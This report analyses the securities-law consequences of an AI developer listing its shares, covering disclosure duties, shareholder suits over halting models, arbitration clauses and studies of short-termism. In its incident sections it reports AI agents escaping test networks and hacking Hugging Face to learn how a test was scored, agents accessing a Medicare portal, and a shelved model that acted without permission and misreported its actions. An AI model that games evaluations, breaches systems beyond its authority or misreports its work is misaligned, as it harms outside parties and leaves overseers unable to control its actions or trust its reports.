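A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In March 2018 Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that such problems could harm its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and shareholders sued. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let the main claims proceed, because investors reading the reports would have thought the risk was still hypothetical. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

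The same court went further in a case against Facebook. The company had warned that someone could misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business, but in 2023 the court held that the warning could still mislead because it presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Courts elsewhere have been more willing to treat risk factors as statements only about the future, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings apply.

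Anthropic described a September 2025 incident in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets, NDTV Profit reports. It also cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously, according to the Hindustan Times. Its own models may have been responsible for some of these incidents, since Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the company disclosed cases in which four models reached outside systems during security tests.

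Anthropic also warned that hackers could access its internal data. On the day of the public filing, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a cybersecurity firm only a few months old, had done so in less than 12 hours, according to Anadolu Agency's *Birkaç aylık şirketin, Anthropic'in iç verilerine 12 saatten kısa sürede sızdığı bildirildi*. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. If that access was material, a prospectus that warned only of future break-ins would have the same fault as Alphabet's reports.

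### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show what these rules might have required a listed company to disclose. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test and broke out of their networks through previously unknown software flaws, the Hindustan Times reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored.

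In August OpenAI learned that its agents had also gained access to a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. It told the government on 10 September. Later that month it publicly disclosed that its agents had probed government websites, according to the Associated Press.

Suppose OpenAI Group had listed early in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a listed OpenAI would have had to file |
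|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, as OpenAI did not yet know |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | An 8-K within four business days of deciding that it was a material incident on OpenAI's own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | Nothing more, unless the 8-K was still due |
| By 14 August | Second-quarter report due | Material changes to the risk factors |
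| August | OpenAI learned of the Medicare access | Possibly nothing at once |
| 10 September | OpenAI told the government | Nothing because of that report |
| By 16 November | Third-quarter report due | Updated risk factors and any material effects of either incident |

The cyber item on Form 8-K covers an unauthorized event on or through a company's systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The event can be an accident, so it would not matter that no human hacker took part. The escape from OpenAI's test networks would probably count, because the agents defeated controls on OpenAI's own systems. The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not count as an incident for OpenAI, because the item generally covers damage to systems that the company owns or uses.

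OpenAI would then have had to decide without unreasonable delay whether the escape was material, and harm to its reputation would have counted. If it had decided on 20 July that the escape was material, the 8-K would have been due on 24 July. A lawyer might have argued that the agents did little damage to OpenAI's own systems, but that would have been hard to defend once the company had paused some of its training in August. OpenAI actually announced the attack the day after it identified its agents, so the 8-K would not have made disclosure much faster, but it would have required a formal account of the effects on the company.

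The Medicare incident would have been easier to keep quiet. If the agents misused internet access they had been given, they may not have endangered OpenAI's systems, in which case the cyber item would not apply. Much would depend on whether they reached patients' records or only public information. If the incident was material, the exchange's rule on prompt disclosure would apply, though OpenAI could have asked for time to investigate. Even under the cyber item, the US attorney general can delay a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

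OpenAI's report to the government would not have required it to tell the public. Regulation FD, the SEC's rule against selective disclosure, covers disclosures to investors and market professionals, not to government officials. Some AI safety laws impose their own reporting duties on private developers as well as listed ones.

Each public statement by OpenAI would have made it riskier to stay silent about an incident. If it knew about the Medicare incident when it filed its second-quarter report and described the Hugging Face incident as an isolated case, it would have told a half-truth. Selling shares would have been harder still, because a listed company selling shares to the public would have to disclose a material incident to everyone or postpone the sale. In September OpenAI was asking investors for $30 billion, and a private company can tell such investors about an incident in confidence.

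Half-yearly reporting would have allowed a longer delay in disclosure. A company that filed its first-half report in early August and learned of the Medicare access a week later might not have had to update its risk factors until its annual report in early 2027.

### Boilerplate and caution

Companies have good reason to write long risk sections. After an IPO, federal law protects many forecasts from private lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, so lawyers have little reason to delete a warning. Mowshowitz found much of Anthropic's S-1 repetitive, and the repetition makes an important admission easier to miss. In the early version, Anthropic gave risks nearly twice as many pages as the description of its business. This is close to the avalanche of disclosure that Marshall feared, though it happens because companies fear lawsuits even under the higher standard he chose.

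Speaking frankly about AI risks also exposes a company to legal risk. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", Chakravorti notes. Internal documents can be more damaging than public statements. In the Alphabet case, shareholders relied on a memo in which Google staff warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. A company's lawyers might conclude that Alphabet should have told investors about the flaw, or that staff should not have put the warning in writing.

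If AI companies discourage researchers from writing candid memos about risk, safety will suffer. A researcher who finds that a model conceals its objectives needs to say so plainly and include the evidence, so that the people deciding on a release can check it. A vaguer memo might protect the company in court but make it harder for the Safety and Security Committee to see why it should order a halt.

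Publishing a finding often protects a company legally better than withholding it, because investors can't easily claim that the company hid what it had told everyone. A listed company also has less to gain from secrecy if it expects the result to leak. Anthropic's admission that its alignment measurements may get worse suggests that lawyers sometimes accept this reasoning. But Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether its researchers have become more guarded.

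### Speaking during an offering

The law also limits what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares. Before the S-1 becomes public, the company generally may not offer shares to ordinary investors, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest as an offer. That is why Anthropic (2026) announced its draft S-1 in June with a bare notice that gave no price or number of shares. Once the S-1 is public, executives can make offers in conversation, but rules still restrict written ones. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's IPO, so Google added the interview to its prospectus.

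Companies often say as little as possible about their filings. When the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its S-1, a long document that discusses the dangers of AI, the company declined to comment and cited the quiet-period rules.

These limits are aimed at sales talk and should not prevent a company from warning people about a dangerous model. Before listing, a company can keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers, which would probably include safety reports on its current models. The exemption does not cover forecasts, which is awkward for AI developers because many of their most important warnings are forecasts. A prediction that the next model could carry out a huge cyberattack may also persuade investors that the company has powerful technology to sell.

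Amodei kept making such predictions. In September, three months after Anthropic submitted its draft, he warned that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet within six to 12 months, Mint reports. On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, he announced in an article that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment standards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. No 8-K item specifically required him to explain the delay, but he wrote that it was a precaution and that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. If Anthropic knew of one, that explanation could mislead investors, whereas saying nothing about the cause might not have.

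## Lawsuits when a listed AI company delays or halts a product

A shareholder who loses money when an AI developer halts a model must challenge either something the company said earlier or how its directors behaved, because stopping a product is not in itself fraud. Shareholders can do this in five main ways under American law.

| Claim | What the shareholder must prove | Who gets any money |
|---|---|---|
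| Section 11 of the Securities Act | The registration statement contained a material falsehood, or omitted a required fact, when it took effect | Buyers of shares sold under it |
| Rule 10b-5 | A materially misleading statement, intent or recklessness, reliance, and a loss that resulted | People who traded at the distorted price |
| Breach of directors' duty | Usually disloyalty, bad faith or a conflict of interest | Usually the company |
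| Failure of oversight (*Caremark*) | Directors in bad faith set up no system to monitor a central risk, or ignored its warnings | The company |
| Balancing suit against a PBC | Directors failed to weigh the three interests, and the law's protection for informed, disinterested decisions does not apply | Usually nobody, since a court order is the realistic aim |

Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 are federal rules about what a company tells investors. The other claims come from Delaware law and concern how directors run the company.

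### What the company said before the halt

Section 11 is the harshest of these rules for a newly listed company. Shareholders generally don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or that they relied on the false statement, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains. If the S-1 was materially wrong, the company has almost no defence, but its directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully.

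The strength of a buyer's claim depends heavily on when the bad news arose. Suppose OpenAI's S-1 promised a new model for the autumn of 2027. If the model had already failed its safety tests when the S-1 took effect, buyers would have a strong claim. If it failed a month later, the S-1 would have been accurate when they bought, and a later halt would not make it false.

Section 11 damages cover only losses below the offering price. If OpenAI raised $20 billion and the shares then fell 10% below that price, buyers who still held them could claim about $2 billion at most, less any part of the fall that OpenAI could show had another cause. In a 2023 case against the software company Slack, the Supreme Court confirmed that buyers must also trace their shares to the faulty registration statement. Tracing becomes very hard once a lock-up ends and insiders' shares trade alongside those from the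 IPO.

Rule 10b-5 covers far more statements, including earnings calls and social media posts, and it already applies to OpenAI's private share sales. But shareholders must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was extremely reckless about whether it was. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, their complaint must contain facts that strongly suggest such knowledge or recklessness before they can demand the company's internal documents.

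A listing makes it much easier for investors to show that they relied on a company's misstatement, as a securities fraud suit requires. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court let judges presume that people who buy in an efficient market rely on the price, and therefore on the public statements that helped set it. Thousands of buyers can then sue as a class without each proving what they read.

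The 1995 law also protects forecasts, such as a planned release date, that a company labels as forecasts and accompanies with meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, the company wins if shareholders can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. In 2017, Tesla told investors it was "on track" to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week that year, but it fell far short. Shareholders sued, alleging that managers had known the goal was out of reach. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit treated the statement as a protected forecast and upheld the dismissal of the suit.

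Congress excluded IPOs from the statutory protection for forecasts. If OpenAI put a release date in its S-1 or repeated one on its roadshow, it would have to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. That defence is less certain, so OpenAI's lawyers would probably want to keep release dates out of the prospectus, along with the 2027 revenue forecast it gave private investors.

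### How the directors decided

The business judgment rule would make it hard for shareholders to win a claim that directors breached their ordinary duties by halting a model. Shareholders would have a stronger case with evidence that a director profited from the delay, or that the board knowingly approved a false statement to investors, which Delaware law treats as disloyal.

The oversight claim takes its name from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a healthcare company. Shareholders must show that directors made no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk, or that they saw warnings and consciously did nothing. Almost all such claims failed until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak, and the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

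Model safety is as central to an AI developer as clean factories are to an ice cream maker. A halt would normally help the directors in a *Caremark* case, because it shows that warnings reached someone who acted on them. Releasing a model after ignoring bad test results is the greater legal risk.

OpenAI has an unusual weakness here because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so a shareholder could argue that OpenAI Group's own board has no comparable system. The argument would probably fail, since nine people sit on both boards and the committee's chair can attend OpenAI Group's meetings. But minutes showing that OpenAI Group's directors regularly discussed safety reports would be stronger evidence against it than the overlap in membership.

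### The two-million-dollar threshold

A listing would change who can bring a balancing suit. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed, they need only 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% of OpenAI Group is worth $25 billion. Only a few holders, such as Microsoft, SoftBank and the Foundation, could meet that 2% threshold now. After a listing, 100 people with $20,000 of stock each could together meet the lower threshold of $2 million.

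The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), an earlier version of Section 367, provided that holders above the threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", meaning one on the company's behalf. The current version instead bars holders below the threshold from bringing any action to enforce the balancing duty, so they can't avoid the threshold by presenting the same complaint as a personal claim.

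Anyone suing on OpenAI Group's behalf would also normally need to have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so an investor who bought $2 million of shares after reading about a halt could not bring a derivative suit over it. The plaintiff would also have to ask the board to have the company sue, or show why the directors could not consider that request fairly.

Even a suit that cleared these hurdles could achieve little against a halt, because section 365 protects informed and disinterested decisions. A board that had read the test results and voted to delay a deceptive model would easily meet that standard. If the directors had never discussed the cost to shareholders, a judge might order them to reconsider, but they could then make the same decision and record that they had considered the cost. They could also cite OpenAI's safety clause. Damages would be very unlikely without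 a conflict of interest.

The same threshold would let shareholders sue for the opposite reason. An investor worried about safety could buy $2 million of stock and later claim that the directors had released a dangerous model because they gave too much weight to profit. A safety group could therefore gain legal standing that the mission's beneficiaries lack by buying stock, but it would still have to overcome the same protection for informed and disinterested directors.

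### If OpenAI had been listed when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October through ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations but could not identify them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

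Suppose OpenAI Group had listed early in 2026 and its shares fell 8% when the news came out on 28 September. If investors had bought $10 billion of stock since the second-quarter report on 10 August and still held it, they would have lost about $800 million. Whether they could recover any of it would depend on what OpenAI had told them.

#### No forecast

If OpenAI had never mentioned a release date, and investors had expected a new model in the autumn only because the company releases them often, a Rule 10b-5 claim would fail at the start. Shareholders could not identify a false statement, and silence alone is not fraud. Section 11 would not help them either, unless the S-1 from early 2026 had been wrong when it took effect.

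Shareholders could still file a balancing suit and might point out that the model had improved in some ways. Jain said it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, which customers would probably value. But the directors would only need to show that they had considered the test results and had no personal stake in the delay. An oversight claim would be even weaker, since OpenAI's tests had found the problem before any customer used the model.

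#### A forecast with warnings

Suppose OpenAI told investors on 10 August that it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It also said that staff test every model for deception and unauthorized actions, that these tests were not finished, and that bad results could delay or cancel the release. If all this was true, the 1995 law should defeat a Rule 10b-5 suit. A vague warning about "unforeseen events" would offer much less protection.

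OpenAI's duties after the results arrived are harder to determine. Suppose executives learned on 10 September that the model had failed and waited until 28 September to shelve it. Companies generally have no duty to update a forecast that was honest when they made it, though some courts recognize exceptions. OpenAI could probably have stayed silent while it decided what to do. If an executive had repeated the October date at a conference on 15 September, shareholders would have had a much better case, because the old warnings would have described a failure that had already happened as only a possibility.

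The claims against the directors would be as weak as before, because directors do not breach their duty when the company misses a target it had honestly described as uncertain.

#### Known failures concealed

Finally, if executives already knew about the two bad evaluations on 10 August but told investors that the model had "passed its safety tests" and would come out in October, the protection for forecasts would not cover the claim about the tests, because it describes the present. Shareholders who could show what the executives knew would have a strong Rule 10b-5 case, and the $800 million loss would be a reasonable starting point for damages. OpenAI would argue that part of the fall came from losing the product and would have happened anyway.

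OpenAI's best defence would be that a model that failed a test in August could still be released in October, since developers often fix such problems by training a model further. That argument might justify the forecast of a release date, but not the claim that the model had passed.

If OpenAI had also sold new shares in September under a registration statement that repeated the claim, buyers could sue under section 11 without proving that anyone knew it was false. Directors who had approved the statement knowing the claim was false could also be sued for disloyalty. If directors had seen the results and consciously ignored them, shareholders could add a *Caremark* claim, but only for the harm this caused the company.

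Even in this version, the halt itself would be lawful. But it would expose the earlier lie, so the executives who told it might be tempted to release the model rather than explain why they could not.

### The cost of stopping Vioxx and the 737 MAX

Merck, an American drugmaker, withdrew its painkiller Vioxx on 30 September 2004, within days of learning that a trial had linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes. Its chief executive said the company could probably have kept selling the drug with a stronger warning. Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year. Merck's shares fell 27% on the day of the withdrawal, cutting the company's value by roughly $27 billion.

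Shareholders sued over what Merck had said before the withdrawal. In a study published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart, which would mean Vioxx did not harm it. Investors claimed that Merck knew this explanation was wrong. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that they had sued in time, and in 2016 Merck agreed to pay about $1.06 billion, including lawyers' fees.

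Merck had already agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' injury claims, and in 2011 it agreed to pay the government $950 million over its marketing of Vioxx. The three settlements, which total almost $6.9 billion, resolved claims about Merck's conduct while Vioxx was on sale, not its decision to withdraw the drug.

Withdrawing Vioxx earlier might not have been cheaper for Merck. It sold nearly $10 billion of the drug from 2000 to 2003, more than it later paid in settlements, although manufacturing and legal costs would narrow the gap. Despite the expense of the lawsuits, a company that cared only about money might still have kept selling.

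In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Boeing kept the aircraft in service while it worked on a software fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, and regulators around the world grounded the plane. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing about $20 billion.

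Shareholders brought a *Caremark* suit in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first 737 MAX crash mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the central claims proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Investors also brought a Rule 10b-5 suit in Chicago.

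The *Caremark* settlement was unusually large for such a case, but it was only about 1% of the cost of the grounding. Boeing's main financial penalty for not stopping was losing the use of the plane and customers' trust. Grounding the plane after the first crash would also have cost billions, so Boeing could not have saved the whole $20 billion.

Shareholders would find it harder today to build a case like the one against Boeing. Boeing's shareholders based their complaint on internal documents they obtained under Delaware's law on inspecting company records. Senate Bill 21 narrowed that law in 2025, and shareholders can now usually see only formal records such as board minutes.

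OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before it had any customers, so it gave up future sales but had no users to compensate. Stopping at that stage should usually be much cheaper than a recall. But going ahead with a harmful product may also cost an AI developer less than it cost Merck or Boeing, because the victims of an AI-assisted fraud or cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, whereas investigators could link each plane crash to specific software.

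### Arbitration clauses and class actions

Companies can make shareholder suits less costly by controlling where and how investors bring them. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court let companies require shareholders to bring Securities Act claims, including section 11 claims, only in federal court, according to The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026). A California appeals court enforced such a clause for the electric carmaker Rivian in April 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *California Appellate Court Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action* (2025). OpenAI would probably adopt a similar clause to avoid fighting the same claim in both state and federal courts, but investors could still sue as a class.

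Mandatory arbitration could prevent shareholders from bringing a class action. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private tribunal and can require each investor to bring a separate claim. Someone who lost $800 on OpenAI shares would have little reason to pay lawyers and expert witnesses to prove fraud. A million such investors would together have lost $800 million, enough to make a class action worthwhile.

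The SEC historically opposed mandatory arbitration clauses. It could discourage them because companies normally ask it to declare their registration statements effective on a chosen date. In September 2025 it reversed this position by a vote of 3 to 1, according to Weil's *The SEC's New Policy Statement Regarding Effectiveness Of Registration Statements* (2025). The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) explains that a mandatory arbitration clause will no longer affect its decision on these requests as long as the company discloses the clause properly.

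The SEC relied on Supreme Court rulings that enforced arbitration agreements between brokers and their customers. It also cited a 2013 antitrust case in which the Court upheld an arbitration clause even though pursuing a claim alone would have cost more than the claimant could win. But the SEC took no position on whether any particular shareholder arbitration clause is enforceable, and none of those cases involved an agreement between a company and its shareholders.

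SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas, became the first major company to use the new policy when it listed in June 2026. Its bylaws send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, which began hearing cases in 2024. If that court lacks jurisdiction, the dispute goes to arbitration. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), the law professor Mohsen Manesh explains that Rule 10b-5 claims end up in arbitration because only federal courts can hear them, while section 11 claims stay in the Texas court. SpaceX bars class actions both in that court and in arbitration.

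SpaceX's ban on class actions is on firmer legal ground in arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally supports agreements to bring claims individually. SpaceX couldn't rely on that statute to defend the ban in court. Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer* reported that there was very little case law on class action bans that stand apart from an arbitration clause. Jarvis's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (2026) reported lawyers' warnings that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. SpaceX's bylaws are meant to limit that problem by putting similar claims on hold while a test case goes ahead, but the result doesn't bind the other shareholders.

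SpaceX also requires anyone bringing a derivative suit to own 3% of its stock. At its IPO valuation of $1.77 trillion, that was about $53 billion, compared with $2 million under section 367.

OpenAI could not easily copy SpaceX's use of mandatory arbitration while it remains a Delaware company. Delaware changed its law in 2025 so that companies can restrict where shareholders bring other claims only if shareholders can still use at least one Delaware court with jurisdiction. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* describes this as "effectively precluding mandatory arbitration". A company might argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the state's rule. Manesh has replied that Delaware is itself a party to the contract between a company and its shareholders, so without the state's consent there is no arbitration agreement to enforce. In October 2026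 Consumer Finance Monitor described his theory as novel and the question as unresolved.

OpenAI could try to move its incorporation to Texas, but it promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. By moving, it would also lose the Delaware statute and rulings that protect its directors when they put the mission ahead of profit. Investors might also object. CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, opposed SpaceX's rules. As of October, Manesh knew of only one other public company, Zion Oil & Gas, that had adopted an arbitration bylaw since the SEC changed its policy.

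An arbitration clause would save OpenAI some of the cost of defending weak suits after its share price fell. But the clause would most help a company that had misled investors about a model, because a company that had described its tests honestly would already have a good defence to a claim over a halted product.

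## Evidence on short-term thinking in listed and private firms

Shareholders would rarely win a lawsuit over an honest decision to halt a model, but a listing could still change what managers are willing to do. The usual fear is that the stock market makes them chase quarterly results. Research on ordinary companies partly supports this fear. Finance chiefs admit they would give up long-run value to meet profit targets, and workers suffer more injuries at companies that only just meet theirs. But companies in industries that need a lot of outside money, as OpenAI does, seem to do more research when they are listed.

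### What short-termism means

Short-termism means giving up long-run value to improve near-term results. Suppose a company can spend $100 now on a project that will return $116 in a year, and its investors expect 12% from projects that risky. That return is worth about $103.60 today. If managers reject the project to protect this quarter's profit, they give up about $3.60 in value.

A company might reject the same project because it can't raise the $100, a problem a listing could solve. Or it might reject the project because its owners want money soon and expect a 20% annual return for waiting. The project would then be worth less than $97 to them, so they would lose nothing by turning it down.

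Even a company free of short-termism could release an AI model it ought to hold back. A factory owner who plans 30 years ahead may still pollute a river if the harm falls on other people. Similarly, patient shareholders should support halting a dangerous AI model if it would eventually ruin its developer, but they might not if most of the damage would fall on outsiders.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) sets out an explanation from economics for why short-termism can persist even if investors see through it. Investors don't know which projects a company should pursue, so they use today's profit to predict tomorrow's. A manager who cares about today's share price can try to raise it by skipping a good project whose costs come early. Investors know this and mark down the profits they see. But a manager who invested properly would report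 lower profits and have them marked down just the same, so managers keep skipping good projects.

### Why listed and private firms are hard to compare

Companies choose whether and when to list, so simple comparisons of listed and private firms can mislead in either direction. A drug company may list just after its best discovery. Its later work would probably look less impressive even if it had stayed private, and a researcher might wrongly blame the stock market. Another company may list because it has already decided to build factories, and a researcher might then attribute to the listing investment that would have happened anyway.

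Researchers can't choose at random which companies list, so some match listed companies with similar private ones, and others follow the same companies before and after an IPO. Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data, such as size and industry, so it can miss others, such as a founder's ambition. The most convincing studies use a chance event that led some companies to list and kept others private.

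### What finance chiefs say they would do

The best-known evidence of short-termism comes from *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which surveyed more than 400 executives, mostly chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 more. About 80% of respondents at listed companies said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to reach a profit target. About 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value.

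General questions like these can be interpreted in different ways, so the researchers also described a specific project that would return 16% at a company whose investors expected 12%. Executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average if the company would still exactly meet analysts' profit forecast. The chance fell to 59% if the same project would make the company miss the forecast by ten cents a share.

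Technology companies seemed more sensitive than others. In the second case, their executives put the chance at about 51%, compared with 61% at other companies. The chance was also lower at companies that gave investors a lot of guidance about future profits (56%) than at those that gave little (64%). Some of the pressure may therefore come from targets companies set for themselves.

Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and their answers may differ from what they actually do. Graham and colleagues suspected that executives would understate such behaviour, since few people like to admit to destroying value. But some may have exaggerated, or repeated what they had learned at business school. Most of the answers date from November 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives may have preferred cutting real spending to adjusting the accounts.

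The survey's bigger weakness as evidence about listing is that executives at the 46 private companies it included gave much the same answers. About 86% said they would cut spending to reach a target and 59% would delay a project, slightly more than at listed companies. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that private companies, which also have owners and lenders who set targets, are more patient.

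Losses made a clearer difference than listing did. Among listed companies, 71% of unprofitable firms would delay a project to reach a target, compared with 51% of profitable firms. Because OpenAI is making losses, this result is worrying whether or not it lists.

### Whether listed companies invest less

Asker and colleagues matched 2,595 listed American companies with 1,476 private ones of similar size in the same industries, and compared their investment from 2002 to 2011. They used financial statements that accounting firms had supplied anonymously. The private companies increased their fixed assets by an average of 6.8% of total assets a year, and the listed ones by 3.7%.

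Private companies' investment responded more to improved opportunities, as measured by sales growth. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, private companies raised investment by about 1.2% of their assets and listed companies by only 0.3%. This suggests that waste by private companies doesn't fully explain the gap in investment, because owners who only wanted a bigger company would have less reason to wait for good opportunities.

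The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to news about profits, as would be expected if short-termism caused it. Where profit news hardly moved prices, listed and private firms reacted about equally to new opportunities. Listed companies also reacted less when more of their stock belonged to investors who trade often, although that result was statistically weaker. Index funds rarely trade on profit news, so they should put less short-term pressure on companies.

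Asker and colleagues also followed 90 companies whose IPOs raised no new money and only let existing owners sell. After listing, these companies invested less and responded less to investment opportunities. Comparing each company before and after its IPO removes permanent differences between companies, but owners may have chosen to sell just as the best opportunities were running out. The researchers do not claim that the listing caused the change.

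The data on private companies don't separate out research spending, which matters a lot at an AI developer. The comparison also involves mostly small companies, with 71% of the matched listed firms coming from the smallest tenth of the stock market. The largest listed companies, a group OpenAI would join on its first day of trading, responded to investment opportunities even more strongly than the private firms did.

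OpenAI is also an unusual private company. According to a Federal Reserve survey that Asker and colleagues cite, 94% of the larger private companies in America had fewer than ten shareholders, and a controlling shareholder managed 83% of them. Their study therefore mostly compares owner-run companies with companies run by hired managers. OpenAI already has hired managers and many outside investors, so a listing would change less there than at a family firm.

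Asker and colleagues mention research that found American manufacturers did not become more productive after going private. This is some evidence against the view that stock market pressure does serious damage, since removing it should have helped.

### What happens to inventors after an IPO

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because share prices happen to fall while they are collecting orders from investors. Two similar companies might therefore file in the same year, and only the one that avoided a market fall would go public. Bernstein used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after filing to separate the effect of listing from the qualities of the companies that listed.

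He measured each patent's quality by how often later patents cited it. In the five years after the IPO, listing reduced the quality of companies' own inventions by about 40%, while the number of patents stayed the same. Important inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies hired new inventors and bought other firms for their technology. Almost a third of the patents they held over this period came from these acquisitions, and they were better than the ones the companies produced themselves.

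The method assumes that a short market movement has no other lasting effect on research. Bernstein tested this by checking whether Nasdaq movements outside the order-taking period predicted later inventions, and found that they didn't. The sample is a good size, with nearly 40,000 patents from technology companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, but almost a third of the withdrawals came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013). Companies that failed to list that year then faced an unusual market, which may have affected the comparison.

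Short-termism is only one possible explanation for the 40% fall. Bernstein found some support for the idea that managers avoid risky research because they fear for their careers. But private companies may have been doing too much speculative research, or the money from an IPO may let a company turn its inventions into products. Later research comparing completed and withdrawn IPOs in several countries found that profits rose after listing, which fits the last explanation.

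Some of this loss of staff may already have happened at OpenAI, because tender offers have let employees sell stock. A listing would make it easier to sell and leave. If safety researchers left along with the inventors, the company could lose people who would have argued for a halt. Patent records can't show whether that would happen.

### Companies that depend on outside money

Acharya and Xu (2017), in *Financial dependence and innovation*, found much more favorable evidence on listing. They compared 1,717 pairs of listed and private American companies from 1994 to 2004, matched by size and industry. They separated industries where companies typically invest more than their business brings in and so need outside money, such as biotechnology, from those where companies can fund their own investment, such as tobacco.

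Acharya and Xu found that in industries that needed outside money, listed companies spent more on research and had about four more patents a year than comparable private ones. Other companies cited the listed companies' patents more often, and those patents drew on a wider range of technologies. In industries that could fund themselves, they found no significant difference. Their explanation is that access to the stock market helps companies more when they are short of money.

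In industries where companies need to sell stock again, listed companies did less to boost short-term profits by changing their real operations, and the more innovative ones did less still. Acharya and Xu suggest that these companies want to protect their reputation with investors because they will need investors' trust at the next share sale.

Companies that expect to do more research may be more likely to list, so Acharya and Xu tried several ways to correct for this selection. In one, they took companies that had withdrawn an IPO and compared those that later listed with those that never did. In industries that needed outside money, the companies that listed increased their research spending and produced more patents, and more original ones. This is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's finding that quality fell. His estimate is an average over all kinds of companies, so it may hide a benefit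 to those short of money. The two studies also use different methods, and neither is conclusive.

*Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (2021), by Feldman and colleagues, used tax returns from a representative sample of American corporations, adjusted so that the listed and private groups resembled each other. The listed companies invested more, particularly in research. Companies also shifted their investment towards research after an IPO and away from it after going private. These findings on research fill the largest gap in the work of Asker and colleagues, though companies may list because they are planning more research.

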